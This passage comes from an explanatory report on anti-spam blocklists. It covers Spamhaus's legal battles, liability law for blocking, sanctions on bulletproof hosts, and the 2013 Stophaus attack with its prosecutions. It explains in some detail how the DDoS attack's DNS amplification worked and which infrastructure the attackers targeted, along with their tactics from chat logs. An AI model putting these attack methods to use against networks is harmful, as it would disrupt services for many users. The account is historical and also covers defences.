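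Each of the eight administrators can still drop the list, but that would let in more spam, and the only benefit would be receiving mail from a company they may never have heard of. A more accurate list gives its publisher more power, because administrators have less reason to check a list that is usually right.

Competition law offers a blocklisted company only limited help. The US ban on group boycotts requires an agreement, and networks that independently use the same blocklist may not have made one. EU law also prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position, even without an agreement, but the blocklisted company would have to prove both the dominance and the abuse.

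### e360 Insight v. Spamhaus

David Linhardt ran e360 Insight, an Illinois company that sent marketing email for other businesses. In December 2003, Spamhaus listed him and the company on ROKSO, its Register of Known Spam Operations, which names people and companies that at least three internet providers have dropped for breaking their terms. Linhardt said no provider had dropped e360 for this reason. In 2006, he and e360 sued Spamhaus for defamation and for interfering with existing and future contracts.

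Spamhaus moved the case to a federal court and raised 14 defences, including that the court had no jurisdiction over a British organisation. A month later, its lawyer announced that Spamhaus wanted to withdraw its answer and take no further part in the case. The judge, Charles Kocoras, asked, "Do they want to lose?" Spamhaus later explained that it had received conflicting legal advice.

On 13 September 2006 the court entered a default judgment for $11,715,000, the full amount in Linhardt's affidavit. About $2.5 million was for lost contracts and the rest for the lost value of the business. The court also ordered Spamhaus to stop listing e360 unless it had "clear and convincing evidence" that e360 had broken US law, and to post a notice saying e360 was not a spammer.

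e360 then complained that Spamhaus was not complying and asked the court to have its domain name suspended. This could have disabled the blocklists for everyone who looked up addresses through that domain. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *e360 Insight vs. The Spamhaus Project* (2006), refused. Neither the registrar nor ICANN, which coordinates domain names, was a party to the case, and a suspension would have stopped all of Spamhaus's lawful activities on the domain too.

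In *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007), the Seventh Circuit upheld the default judgment because Spamhaus had deliberately abandoned its defences, including its objection to jurisdiction. But the court vacated the damages award and the injunction. Linhardt's affidavit totalled e360's claimed losses without showing that e360 would have earned the money. The default established only that the listing was false when Spamhaus first published it, which did not entitle e360 to "a free pass for all time" if Spamhaus found new evidence. The default also gave the court no reason to replace Spamhaus's own criteria for a spammer with a test based on US law. The judges added that injunctions against defamation raise sensitive free-speech questions, which they left undecided.

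The case went back for a trial on damages, and e360 hurt its own case. Linhardt repeatedly failed to appear for questioning, and the company missed deadlines, then named 16 new witnesses and raised its claim to $135 million. The court excluded the witnesses and any damages above the original figure. By the closing argument, e360 had cut its claim to $30 million. In 2010 Kocoras awarded $27,002, which covered one more month of payments from three lost customers and a dollar for each of the other two claims.

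The Seventh Circuit cut the damages award to e360 to $3 in 2011. The $27,000 was revenue rather than profit, and e360 had not shown how much it would have spent to earn it. Spamhaus called the result a "victory", and financially it was, but the finding of liability stood. Because Spamhaus had defaulted, no court had examined whether e360 was a spammer.

The case also shows how hard it is to prove the cost of a listing. Spamhaus gave its list away without recording who used it, so its staff were unlikely to know how many of e360's messages other networks had refused. A listed company may have to collect that evidence from hundreds of networks that have no reason to help.

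### Protection for blocking in US law

Spamhaus might have won on liability if it had defended the case. Eric Goldman's blog, in *Judge Kocoras Cuts Down $11MM Award Against Spamhaus to $27,000*, argues that it had a viable defence under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which "got lost in the procedural quagmire". This 1996 law protects two kinds of action:

- Providers and users of online services are not liable for restricting, in good faith, access to material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".
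- They are not liable for giving others "the technical means" to restrict such material.

The first fits a mail administrator who rejects spam, and the second fits a publisher who supplies the list. Courts have consistently treated spam as "otherwise objectionable", according to CircleID's *spam filtering and social media moderation are the same thing* (2023). In 2009 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the law also covers makers of security software.

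The same court limited section 230's protection in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2019). The two companies sold competing security programs. In 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria and began flagging Enigma's products as potentially unwanted, and Enigma alleged that the change was meant to take its customers. The judges held, by two votes to one, that section 230 does not protect blocking meant to harm a competitor. They found Enigma's allegations sufficient for the case to continue, without deciding whether Malwarebytes had that motive.

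An escalation listing may be harder to defend under section 230 than an ordinary one. The law protects blocking material that the provider or user considers objectionable, but a publisher that lists a host's harmless customers to put pressure on the host may not object to those customers' mail. The publisher could argue that it objects to the network as a whole, but none of these rulings settles the question.

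The Republican National Committee (RNC) tested this protection in a suit against Google, alleging that Gmail sent its fundraising emails to spam for political reasons. An early ruling quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, found that section 230 protected the filter. In 2024 the trial court ruled that section 230 did not bar the RNC's revised complaint, because it alleged bad faith, but dismissed the suit on other grounds. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 January 2026, according to *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. The court rejected the claim that Gmail is a common carrier, like a railway that must accept every passenger, and noted that the RNC was not a Gmail user. It also warned that a duty of care towards senders could deter useful spam filtering.

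In February 2026, a court in Connecticut held that section 230 also bars a suit over spam that Gmail failed to stop (Eric Goldman's blog, *Section 230 Preempts Lawsuit Over Unwanted Gmail Spam*, 2026). These rulings help networks that use blocklists more directly than they help the lists' publishers, since Google was filtering mail for its own users.

Hosting companies have also struggled to get quick relief. In January 2001 a federal court refused to order MAPS to remove the web host Media3 from the RBL, partly because Media3 had not shown that the listing would cause irreparable injury. Internet News reported in *MAPS, Media3 Settle Mail-Blocking Case* that the two sides later settled.

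### Ames v. Spamhaus

Spamhaus had a harder time in England. In February 2014 it put Craig Ames and Robert McGee, two California entrepreneurs, at the top of its public list of the world's ten worst spammers. They sued for libel and complained that Spamhaus had published their addresses and a photograph of McGee. Spamhaus asked the court to dismiss the case without a trial.

Spamhaus argued that the listing had done the pair little harm in England. It had counted only 176 British visitors to the pages about them, and McGee, who owned two cupcake shops, had told it that "Cupcake buyers and motorsports clients don't consult the Spamhaus lists". McGee had also said that the pair left email marketing in 2011. They had in fact stayed until late 2013, and said they had misled Spamhaus in the hope of getting the allegations removed.

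The High Court of Justice let the libel case *Ames v The Spamhaus Project Limited* (2015) go ahead. The judge thought the claimants had a real prospect of proving serious harm to their reputations, as English libel law requires. Spamhaus's own evidence was that more than 2,500 internet providers relied on it, and this good reputation counted against it because it made readers very likely to believe what it wrote. The judge could not say whether Spamhaus would succeed in arguing that the allegations were true or that publishing them was in the public interest.

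The case settled in June 2015, leaving those questions unanswered, and Spamhaus announced that the claimants were paying its legal fees, according to Word to the Wise's *ROKSO lawsuit settled* (2015). The payment suggests the claimants gave up, but the settlement sets no precedent.

Ames and McGee also complained about a register of named people, so the case did not decide whether listing an address range can defame a host. But an SBL record identifies the responsible provider, so a host could try to sue. Under English law, though, a company must show serious financial loss, which would raise the same problems of proof that e360 faced.

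The EU has no close equivalent of the US protection for blocking. Under its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, online intermediaries do not lose their protection from liability for users' content merely because they look for illegal material voluntarily and in good faith. This helps a host that cleans up its network, but it does not stop a sender from suing over blocked mail.

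### "Nobody ever deputized Spamhaus"

Sven Olaf Kamphuis, who spoke for the people attacking Spamhaus in March 2013, complained that "Nobody ever deputized Spamhaus" to decide what belongs on the internet. Techdirt's *Internet Under Attack* did not completely condemn either side. It described Spamhaus's work as important, but said that Spamhaus sometimes went too far and that some users relied too heavily on its list.

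Kamphuis was defending a bulletproof host, but honest companies can make the same complaint. Spamhaus writes the rules, gathers the evidence, decides whom to list and hears the objections. McGee called Spamhaus "unregulated and unaccountable" and cited a 2009 *New York Times* article reporting that the British government was talking to Spamhaus about clearer procedures for challenging a listing.

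In the Ames case, Spamhaus's evidence against the men included reports from two internet providers. The judge saw some support for their lawyer's argument that one of the providers, in Moldova, had reported them because it saw their business's name on Spamhaus's own SBL. If so, Spamhaus was treating a repetition of its own accusation as independent confirmation. A publisher whose lists many people trust has to guard against this, and an outside reviewer would be more likely to notice it.

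Defenders of blocklists reply that the comparison with a court is wrong, because a listing takes away nobody's liberty or property. They also point to four safeguards:

- **Published evidence.** An SBL record gives the reason for the listing, so the host can check it. But the details that publishers keep secret can make an accusation difficult to rebut.
- **Removal procedures.** These correct many mistakes quickly, but SBL applications must come from the host, and Spamhaus judges them itself.
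- **Competition.** Administrators can choose among many lists. This protects them from a bad list, but a listed company gains nothing from a rival list unless its recipients switch to it.
- **Freedom to leave.** The fear of losing users makes publishers careful with large networks, but it does little for a small host.

Users can switch to a competing blocklist or stop using one, which makes publishers accountable to them, but only indirectly to the companies they list. Those companies depend mainly on the evidence and the removal procedure, which the publisher controls.

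A full hearing before every listing would make blocklists useless against spammers who can send millions of messages in a day. The CircleID article objects even to a proposed US law that would have required anyone blocking commercial spam to publish contact details for disputes, because spammers could flood small operators with complaints. An independent appeal after listing would be more practical, at least for the relatively small SBL, since most hosts would probably not appeal.

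### Government sanctions on the same hosts

In 2025 governments began to sanction some of the hosts that blocklists had long targeted. The EU sanctioned Stark Industries and its two leaders on 20 May, and the US sanctioned Aeza Group on 1 July. On 19 November the US, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, a Russian bulletproof host, and Britain also sanctioned Aeza. These sanctions freeze a company's assets and forbid people under the government's jurisdiction to do business with it.

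| | Spamhaus listing | Government sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Minutes to days once Spamhaus has its evidence | Often years after the host starts operating |
| Target | Addresses, prefixes and ASes | Companies and people |
| Proof | Whatever Spamhaus's own policy requires | In Britain, reasonable grounds to suspect; in the EU, a sufficiently solid factual basis; in the US, a record that can survive court review |
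| Reach | Networks anywhere that choose to use the list | Everyone under the government's jurisdiction, with penalties for disobedience |
| Appeal | To Spamhaus | To the government and then to a court |

Governments also impose sanctions without a prior hearing, because a warning would give the target time to move its money. The standard of proof is also well below that of a criminal trial. The main difference is that a sanctioned company can then ask a judge to review the government's reasons and cancel the decision.

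Sanctions are slow, and because they name companies, a host can evade them by changing its name. Stark had been operating for more than three years when the EU sanctioned it. News of the sanctions leaked beforehand, and Recorded Future found that Stark moved its infrastructure to other companies and continued under a new brand. Spamhaus can keep a prefix on its lists whatever the company calls itself. But a blocklist cannot freeze a bank account or make it illegal for a transit provider to take the host's money.

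Even after a government sanctions a hosting company, a transit provider may argue that its customer is a different company from the one on the sanctions list, as aurologic did about Aeza. Sanctions also do not stop Russian providers willing to keep serving a Russian host. A government that wants to isolate such a host still needs other networks to refuse its traffic, and those networks can use blocklists to identify which addresses to refuse.

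### Why registries hesitate to mark addresses unroutable

The regional registries could in theory block a prefix more directly than private blocklists do. Through RPKI, a registry can sign a statement that only AS 0, a number no network uses, may announce the prefix. Networks that check RPKI would then reject every announcement of it.

The registries have argued over using such "AS0" statements even for unallocated addresses, which have no legitimate holder to harm. According to Oliver and colleagues, critics feared that registries would gradually end up operating a global blocklist. They also pointed out that the registries had no round-the-clock staff, so a mistake at night might last until morning.

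By May 2022 the five registries had reached different positions:

| Registry | Position on AS0 for unallocated addresses |
| --- | --- |
| APNIC | In use since September 2020 |
| LACNIC | In use since June 2021 |
| RIPE NCC | Proposed in October 2019, later withdrawn |
| AFRINIC | Proposed in November 2019, not yet in use |
| ARIN | No proposal |

APNIC and LACNIC also limited the effect. They signed the statements under a separate key that RPKI software does not load by default, and recommended using them for alerts rather than automatic filtering.

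Marking a bulletproof host's allocated addresses would go much further, because the registry would have to judge how a customer uses its network. It would also leave networks less choice than a private blocklist does. An administrator who distrusts Spamhaus can use another list, but each region has only one registry, and a network that stopped trusting that registry's key would lose protection against hijacks of the region's prefixes. Spamhaus has been less hesitant than the registries. Oliver and colleagues found 40 unallocated prefixes on DROP, so Spamhaus was already advising networks to refuse addresses that most registries were unwilling to mark.

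## The 2013 attack on Spamhaus and the prosecutions

In March 2013 the operators of several blocklisted hosting companies tried to force Spamhaus off the internet instead of suing it. They used a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a target with traffic from many machines at once. Somebody also set up a fake Spamhaus server that reported every address on the internet as a source of spam. The blocklists kept working. Courts in Britain and the Netherlands later sentenced two people over the attack.

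### CyberBunker loses its connections

The dispute began with CyberBunker, the Dutch bulletproof host that A2B Internet had disconnected in 2011. In 2012 Spamhaus found botnet controllers and pharmacy sites in CyberBunker's address ranges and listed several of them. A Spamhaus member told KrebsOnSecurity (2013) that a man replied rudely and claimed to have his own country, the Republic of Cyberbunker, where no outside law applied. Spamhaus then complained to the companies that connected CyberBunker to the internet. According to Spamhaus, they dropped CyberBunker one by one, and the attack started a few hours after the last one did.

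If this is right, pressure on the transit providers hurt CyberBunker enough to provoke retaliation. But Spamhaus is the only source for the timing, and CyberBunker was not completely isolated. Sven Olaf Kamphuis, who spoke for CyberBunker, ran CB3ROB, a network that provided services to it. On 21 March, several days into the attack, routes from CB3ROB were still reaching at least one other Dutch hosting company.

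### Who joined Stophaus

The attackers called their group Stophaus. Krebs on Security published chat logs from one of the parties and lists 25 members, though being in the chat does not prove that a person took part in the attack. Most of the members ran hosting companies, in countries including Russia, Ukraine, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. Others sold spamming software or counterfeit goods. The list includes someone from A2B Internet, which had a grievance against Spamhaus.

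Several members blamed Spamhaus for their losses. One said it had caused the suspension of more than 50,000 of his clients' domains in the past year, and another said it had caused the loss of 500 of his own. A British teenager known as Narko, who launched much of the attack, had once run botnets from another member's server. When a large European internet provider blocked the server's whole address range, he had to move and lost half his hijacked machines. This is rare first-hand evidence of how blocking an address range can disrupt a criminal's operation, though it is unclear from the logs whether the provider was following a blocklist.

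Narko had met most of the group only days earlier. He became angrier when Spamhaus worked out who the members were and began listing addresses connected with them. On 19 March he wrote that his web host would close his account unless Spamhaus was satisfied. The account was gone less than nine hours later. He complained that the host treated a message from Spamhaus "like it's a request from law enforcement".

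Spamhaus also listed two ranges belonging to another member's company and marked both as escalations. Krebs describes the new listings as retaliation. Spamhaus could reasonably argue that people who attacked it and hosted spammers threatened its users, but listing opponents during a dispute makes it harder for outsiders to trust a publisher's motives.

Narko proposed exploiting these listings. Spamhaus seemed to be listing every address the group's domain pointed to, so he suggested adding the addresses of large, innocent companies to the domain's DNS records. Spamhaus might then list those companies and embarrass itself. The published excerpts don't show whether this worked.

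### How 36 bytes became 3,000

The attackers did not need nearly as much bandwidth as they aimed at Spamhaus. They used DNS amplification, which makes other people's servers do most of the sending:

1. The attacker sends a small DNS request to an open resolver, a DNS server that answers questions from anyone. The request carries a forged return address, so it seems to come from the victim.
2. The resolver sends a much larger reply to the victim, who never asked for it.
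3. The attacker does the same with thousands of other resolvers, and all their replies arrive together.

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which Spamhaus brought in to protect its website, published the numbers. As Prince (2013), in *The DDoS That Knocked Spamhaus Offline (And How We Mitigated It)*, explained, each request was about 36 bytes long and each reply about 3,000. That multiplies the attacker's traffic by about 83, which Prince rounded up to 100. Cloudflare counted more than 30,000 resolvers sending an average of 2.5 megabits per second each:

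30,000 × 2.5 Mbps = 75,000 Mbps = 75 Gbps

The attacker needed to send only 0.75 gigabits per second (Gbps) to produce 75 Gbps with Prince's factor, or 0.9 Gbps with the more exact one. A few rented servers can supply that. Few of the resolvers' owners would have noticed an extra 2.5 Mbps.

A blocklist is little use against such an attack because the victim sees traffic from 30,000 badly configured but mostly legitimate servers, and none from the attacker. Prince compared open resolvers to the open mail relays that spammers used in the 1990s, which also hid the real sender. The Open Resolver Project, which was trying to get open resolvers closed, published a list of 21.7 million that month, so the attack had used about one in 700.

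A network can block packets with forged return addresses by checking that those leaving it carry addresses that belong to it, and discarding the others. *Can Recent Attacks Really Threaten Internet Availability?* (2013), from the EU's network security agency, ENISA, pointed out that engineers had recommended this almost 13 years earlier and that many providers still did not do it. Judging by the chat logs, such measures work. Narko warned Kamphuis not to launch the attack from servers at Leaseweb, a Dutch host, because Leaseweb replaced forged addresses with the real one and "you will ddos your own server".

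Like answering abuse complaints, filtering costs the provider some effort and mostly protects strangers.

### From Spamhaus to the carriers

Sources disagree about when the attack began. Cisco's *Chronology of a DDoS* (2013) reports that Spamhaus's website and part of its email went down at about noon on 16 March, and ENISA gives the same date. Prince's first article gives 18 March, but by then the attackers had already been celebrating for a day. His two articles also differ on whether Spamhaus first contacted Cloudflare on 18 or 19 March. The 18th seems more likely, because Cisco reports that the website recovered at 23:00 that day, and less than two hours later, by their own clock, the attackers noticed that it had moved to Cloudflare.

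The figures for attack traffic in this table are from Prince (2013), in *The DDoS that almost broke the Internet*, and describe what reached Cloudflare:

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 16 March | Spamhaus's website and some of its email go offline |
| 18 March | Cloudflare starts protecting the website against about 10 Gbps |
| 19 March | The attack peaks at about 90 Gbps |
| 21 March | The flood stops for a day, and a Dutch host discovers the false Spamhaus server |
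| 22 March | The attack returns and peaks at 120 Gbps, then stops after four hours |
| From about 23 March | The attackers turn to Cloudflare's carriers and to internet exchanges |

Cisco puts the attack's peak on 22 March at over 140 Gbps. Two other anti-spam services, the Composite Block List and Project Honey Pot, also had trouble that week.

Steve Linford told The Register that only Spamhaus's website and mail server had suffered, and that its DNSBLs had "never once been down" since 2001 (*BIGGEST DDoS in history FAILS to slash interweb arteries*, 2013). The attackers understood that taking down the website would not take down the blocklist. In the logs, Kamphuis tells Narko to leave the website alone and attack the eight name servers for spamhaus.org. Mail servers needed these to find the many machines that answered blocklist queries. Kamphuis expected the blocklist to fail after about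 a day, when the mail servers' stored directions to those machines would have expired. Narko did attack some name servers, but apparently could not keep enough of them down for long enough.

Another member preferred to attack Spamhaus's mail server, because Cloudflare could not protect it and Spamhaus could not process SBL removals without email. He looked forward to administrators "pulling off hair". The main victims would have been other hosting companies that had dealt with a spammer and wanted their addresses delisted.

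### Why anycast held, and where it did not help

A website normally has its server in one place. If the connection there can carry 10 Gbps and 11 Gbps arrives, legitimate visitors can't get through, however good the filtering software behind it. Cloudflare avoided this bottleneck with anycast, in which many data centers announce the same IP address over BGP. Each network then sends traffic for that address to whichever data center its routers rank as nearest.

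Cloudflare had 23 data centres at the time, so the 120 Gbps peak would have been about 5.2 Gbps at each if the attack had divided evenly. The attackers could not choose which data centre received the traffic, because a resolver in Japan sends its reply to an Asian data centre and one in France to a European one. Using thousands of resolvers around the world therefore spread the attack out as well as making it bigger.

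The traffic was not divided evenly, and some data centres were strained. On 20 March Narko noticed that his own connection to Spamhaus's website had moved from Amsterdam to Paris, and guessed that the Amsterdam data centre had failed. Even if he was right, anycast had worked as intended, since it sent visitors to the next data centre. Prince's claim that Cloudflare absorbed the attack without harm to Spamhaus or other customers is probably too optimistic. Members of the group repeatedly reported Spamhaus's website offline on 19 and 20 March, and Krebs says that Cloudflare's own website went down briefly.

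The attackers also hoped that Cloudflare would decide Spamhaus was more trouble than it was worth. Kamphuis asked whether the flood was affecting other customers, because in that case it would be "bye bye spamhaus pretty soon". Narko thought that at some point even a $2,000-a-month plan would not cover the cost. They were using the reasoning behind an escalation listing against Spamhaus. It failed because Cloudflare sold protection against this kind of attack, so it had more at stake than a monthly fee. Keeping a famous customer online was very good advertising, and dropping it would have badly hurt Cloudflare's reputation.

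When the attackers could not overwhelm Cloudflare, they targeted the carriers' routers just before it on the route. An anycast address is shared by machines in many places, but each of these routers is in one place and has its own address, so the attackers could concentrate the flood again. The carriers Cloudflare paid for transit soon filtered the traffic at their borders, and the larger networks upstream then had to carry most of it.

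The attackers also reached several internet exchanges, where many networks connect to shared equipment. Richard Steenbergen, chief technology officer of nLayer, one of Cloudflare's carriers, explained how in a statement reproduced in jmason.ie's *Links for 2013-03-28* (2013). Each network at an exchange has an address from a common block that only the members need to reach. But other networks were passing on routes to these blocks, so attack traffic could come in from outside. Steenbergen thought the attackers had discovered this by accident. Many more people noticed the attack once it reached the exchanges, because smaller networks rely on them more than large ones do.

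Prince advised exchanges to keep these addresses out of the global routing table and to accept traffic for them only from other members.

### 300 gigabits and the "almost broken" internet

Newspapers reported an attack of 300 Gbps, the largest ever made public. Prince wrote that one major tier-1 carrier had told Cloudflare it saw more than 300 Gbps of related traffic, but Cloudflare did not measure this itself.

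Scott Hammack, chief executive of the rival protection company Prolexic, thought the figure "very, very unlikely". His company had never recorded an attack above 160 Gbps, and he suspected that somebody had added separate attacks together. For *Prolexic CEO*, TechWeekEurope checked with an unnamed tier-1 carrier, which reported separate attacks of 295 and 309 Gbps. If those figures are right, Hammack's explanation is wrong, because each attack alone was about 300 Gbps. In an extract that Muffett posted in *Epic #mustread on DDoS*, Steenbergen also confirmed an attack of about 300 Gbps, but called it perhaps 10 to 15% larger than others he had seen. It is unclear whether the unnamed carrier was his company. The security company Arbor Networks included 300 Gbps in its chart of the largest attacks, but had taken the number from others. The figure is plausible, but it depends on statements from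 one or two carriers that published no measurements outsiders could check.

The claim that the attack "almost broke the Internet" is much weaker. It comes from the title of Prince's second article, which originally stated that on 23 March, for a little over an hour, the infrastructure carrying more than half of the London Internet Exchange's usual peak traffic had failed. Cloudflare later withdrew that sentence as badly phrased and wrote only that the attack had affected the exchange and its monitoring systems. By then others had repeated the original statement, including Scientific American's *The Truth behind the "Biggest Cyber Attack in History"*, which was otherwise sceptical of the headlines.

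Most independent evidence points to brief, local trouble:

- The London exchange told the Register that, apart from Cloudflare, it had seen minor congestion in a small part of its network. The Amsterdam exchange reported no disruption.
- Renesys, a company that monitored routing worldwide, saw no widespread disruption, according to Gizmodo. A spokesperson for the carrier NTT had nothing to support claims of global effects either.
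- Thinkbroadband, which measures British users' connection speeds, found no significant slowdown and even a slight improvement on 25 and 26 March, as TechWeekEurope's *‘Biggest DDoS Attack’ Did Not Hurt The Global Internet* reported.
- Netflix, which some reports had described as slow because of the attack, told the Register it had noticed nothing.

ENISA was less dismissive and described "noticeable delays" in Britain, Germany and other parts of Western Europe. Its note relied mostly on press reports and company blogs, so it adds little to them. Prince told InternetNews that the congestion was almost entirely in Europe (*Spamhaus DDoS Attack Doesn't Take Site, CloudFlare CDN or the Internet Down*).

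The size of the exchanges helps to explain this. The Frankfurt exchange alone handled 2.5 terabits per second at peak, more than eight times the reported attack. But no network keeps 300 Gbps of unused capacity at every point, as Steenbergen noted in a passage quoted in *So how big was it really?* (Ashworth, 2013). An attack of this size could therefore overwhelm a particular link or city without threatening the whole internet. Attacks have since become far larger. Cloudflare blocked one of 7.3 terabits per second in May 2025, about 24 times as big, according to *Defending the Internet* (Yoachimik, 2025).

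### The server that listed every address

The flood was an attempt to make Spamhaus unreachable. The false server was more dangerous in one respect, because it gave users a reason to stop trusting Spamhaus's data.

On 21 March the Dutch hosting company Greenhost noticed that its filters were marking a lot of ordinary mail as spam. Greenhost's *Spam?* (2013) describes how its staff found the cause. Queries to one of Spamhaus's 22 public DNS servers were returning 127.0.0.2, the code for an SBL listing, whatever address Greenhost asked about. Greenhost's router was sending these queries to CB3ROB, Kamphuis's network, where somebody had announced a route for the Spamhaus server's address and set up a different DNS server at that address.

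This affected about one lookup in 22, or 5% of Greenhost's incoming mail. Greenhost treated a listing as one of about 30 factors in a spam score, so some of that mail still got through. A mail server that rejected every listed sender would have refused all of it.

The false route covered a single IP address (a /32), and most networks would have ignored it. Greenhost accepted it only because of a mistake in its configuration. In *Re*, a post to the NANOG mailing list, the network engineer Snijders (2013) confirmed the hijack from his own records but called it "hyperlocal". Few mail servers can have received false answers. Another post in the same thread cited a report that CB3ROB had also hijacked a block of 512 US Defense Department addresses for two weeks that month.

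A blocklist user could have caught the false server with the test that Lewis and Sergeant recommend, which is to look up 127.0.0.1. A working list never includes that address, but this server listed every address. Only one of the 22 servers was false, so a single check would probably have missed it. A more careful attacker could have given false answers about only a few companies, which would have been much harder to spot.

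If an attack stops a blocklist from responding, a mail server usually accepts the message, so its users get more spam. False responses instead make the server reject mail from customers and colleagues, and an administrator who has to explain the lost mail may well stop using the list.

The hijack also left better evidence than the flood did. Forged return addresses hid where the flood came from, and ENISA wrote in April 2013 that there was no clear evidence of who was behind it. BGP announcements are public, so other networks had records of the false route. The Stophaus group claimed responsibility for the hijack on Twitter. Kamphuis did not deny it in a comment on Greenhost's article, and added that the DNS software written for the project had logged who was asking about what. Greenhost stopped exchanging routes directly with the network that had sent it the false one.

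### The British and Dutch sentences

British police arrested Narko in April 2013. He was Seth Nolan-Mcdonagh, a Londoner who had been 16 at the time of the attack. In December 2014 he pleaded guilty to five charges, some of them unrelated to Spamhaus. Infosecurity Magazine's *British Spamhaus DDoS Teen Walks Free* reports that the prosecution's evidence included attack code on computers at his home, and that the court heard that he was a "gun for hire" who took websites offline for paying clients. He had £72,000 in a bank account. In the chat he had complained of losing about $350 a month on his hosting business, so the money presumably came from elsewhere.

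In 2015 Southwark Crown Court sentenced him to 240 hours of community service. The judge spared him custody because he had been seriously mentally ill at the time and had since made a "remarkable" recovery.

Spanish police arrested Kamphuis in Barcelona on 25 April 2013, and Spain extradited him to the Netherlands, where he spent 55 days in custody. He was not tried until 2016. Dutch prosecutors charged him with several DDoS attacks on Spamhaus and its partners, with hacking into an IP address (presumably the route hijack), and with taking part in a criminal organisation. They argued that he had ordered Narko to "take it down". His lawyers replied that the teenager alone was responsible, according to SecurityWeek's *Dutchman ‘Who Almost Broke the Internet’ Escapes Jail*.

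Kamphuis gives Narko targets in the logs, which supports the prosecutors on one point. But Krebs reports an allegation that the owner of a Russian hosting company had hired Narko. Both could be true. Kamphuis had also told the *New York Times* that CyberBunker was retaliating against Spamhaus for "abusing their influence". CyberBunker first declined to comment and then denied the attacks.

Kamphuis did not attend the trial. The court sentenced him to 240 days in prison and suspended 185 of them, and he had already served the other 55. He has repeatedly denied taking part. Shortly before the verdict he told a Dutch newspaper that the charges were "nonsense, even if I support them", according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch hacker found guilty of 2013 cyber attack but won’t be jailed*. The court found that he had put "the proper functioning of the internet at risk", a stronger claim than most of the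 measurements support.

Neither man went to prison after being sentenced, and the cases took two years or more. Narko had lost his web hosting account within a day because of a Spamhaus listing. The courts could order an arrest abroad and test the evidence, which Spamhaus could not, but they were far too slow to affect the attack.

### CyberBunker's second bunker

A later German case against CyberBunker's operators concerned what they hosted, not the attack on Spamhaus. From 2013 the business ran from another former NATO bunker, in Germany. About 600 police officers raided the bunker in September 2019, and prosecutors later charged eight people. The services prosecutors named included Flugsvamp, a drug market that allegedly handled about 90% of Sweden's online drug trade. A court in Trier convicted all eight defendants in December 2021.

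In *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021), Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld studied how the German operation stayed connected. They identified three of its prefixes, two of them through old SBL records that described the host as involved with professional spammers and cybercriminals. They searched routing data, recorded every eight hours at five collection points, for signs that transit providers had dropped the operation. They found no change of provider for any of the three prefixes from June 2013 until the raid.

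According to Spamhaus, every upstream provider in the Netherlands eventually yielded to its pressure. In Germany, the providers apparently kept CyberBunker as a customer for years, although Spamhaus had listed its addresses. Kopp and colleagues do not examine why, and their data don't show how hard Spamhaus pressed those providers. Because CyberBunker's connections were stable, a detection system like ASwatch, which looks for networks that keep changing providers, would probably have missed it, even though it was one of the best-known bulletproof hosts in Europe.

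## Attacks that closed anti-spam services, and why others survived

Spamhaus kept its blocklists running through the 2013 attack. Ten years earlier, much smaller attacks had closed three other blocklists in about a month. In 2006, spammers defeated Blue Security, a company that sent complaints to the websites spammers advertised.

### The attacks of 2003

In the summer of 2003, attackers flooded several well-known blocklists with traffic, including those of Spamhaus, SpamCop and SORBS. Osirusoft, which Joe Jared ran on his own company's network, was the first to close. Jared distributed lists that other people compiled, including SPEWS, the anonymous list known for widening its listings. The flood reached up to 1 Gbps, according to Tech Monitor, and Jared closed the service on 26 August.

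Ronald Guilmette, a software developer, ran the Monkeys.com list from his home in California. It listed unsecured proxies, machines that relay strangers' traffic and so hide where spam comes from. The attack began on 19 August, lasted ten days and resumed in September. His estimates of the number of hijacked computers involved ranged from 4,000 to more than 10,000. The attackers also sent millions of spam messages in his name, advertising offensive pornography and giving his home telephone number as the way to opt out. Guilmette tried to interest the FBI but got no reply, and he closed the list on 22 September. He was angriest with the large backbone networks, which he thought could have stopped the hijacked machines.

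Compu-Net, a small internet provider in Tennessee, closed its blocklist before anyone had flooded it with traffic. Spam forged in its employees' names had brought dozens of complaints and threats, which its administrator took as a warning that a flood would follow. Shore (2003) told NANOG in *Another DNS blacklist is taken down* that some mail administrators believed the forgeries and blocked Compu-Net's own mail. With very little effort, the attackers had used other networks' spam filters against a blocklist operator.

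Monkeys.com and Compu-Net each estimated that their lists helped protect more than a million mailboxes. Michelle Sullivan, the founder of SORBS, wrote that only two lists of open proxies were left after Monkeys.com closed, and that the attacks had made her own list "pretty ineffective" (Sullivan and Kibler (2003), in *monkeys.dom UPL DNSBL being DDOSed to death*).

Some network operators doubted that spammers had the skill for such attacks. Steve Linford replied that Spamhaus could watch a spammer directing the hijacked machines through a chat channel. The security company MessageLabs had also checked its records of infected computers for the machines attacking Spamhaus, and found that almost all had the Fizzer worm, which included a tool for flooding targets. This is good evidence about the attack on Spamhaus, but Linford did not show that the same person attacked the other lists. SPEWS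 had also angered honest customers, but they had little reason to attack a list of open proxies, so spammers are the more likely culprits.

### When Osirusoft listed every address

After Jared stopped updating the data, mail servers kept querying Osirusoft's network. He set the list to return 127.0.0.2, the usual code for a listed address, for every address queried. If he had stopped answering instead, most of the servers would have accepted the mail, and their administrators might never have noticed. *Osirusoft Blacklists The World* reports that NSXDavid had telephoned Jared to appeal against a listing and learned that he planned to blacklist "the world".

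Any mail server that rejected every sender on the Osirusoft list now refused all incoming mail. *Someone hacked anti-spam database. World bouncing email* (Scheidell, 2003) relays a report that this happened at the US Federal Trade Commission. Scheidell thought somebody had hacked the database. The developers of SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter, decided to remove Osirusoft from their next release.

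Jared's method got administrators' attention, but it also blocked legitimate mail and did not reach everyone. In May 2008 Osirusoft's website still asked people with blocked mail to tell their recipients' internet providers to stop using the list. Jared explained there that "No response means that the problem gets ignored". Servers that still used the list after nearly five years of false answers probably counted it as one small factor in a spam score or had nobody looking after them.

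The SPEWS data itself survived. Other sites had copies, and administrators who knew about them could switch.

### Blue Security's opt-out requests

Blue Security, an Israeli company with an American office, had about 500,000 members using its Blue Frog program. Singel (2006), in *Under Attack, Spam Fighter Folds*, describes how it worked:
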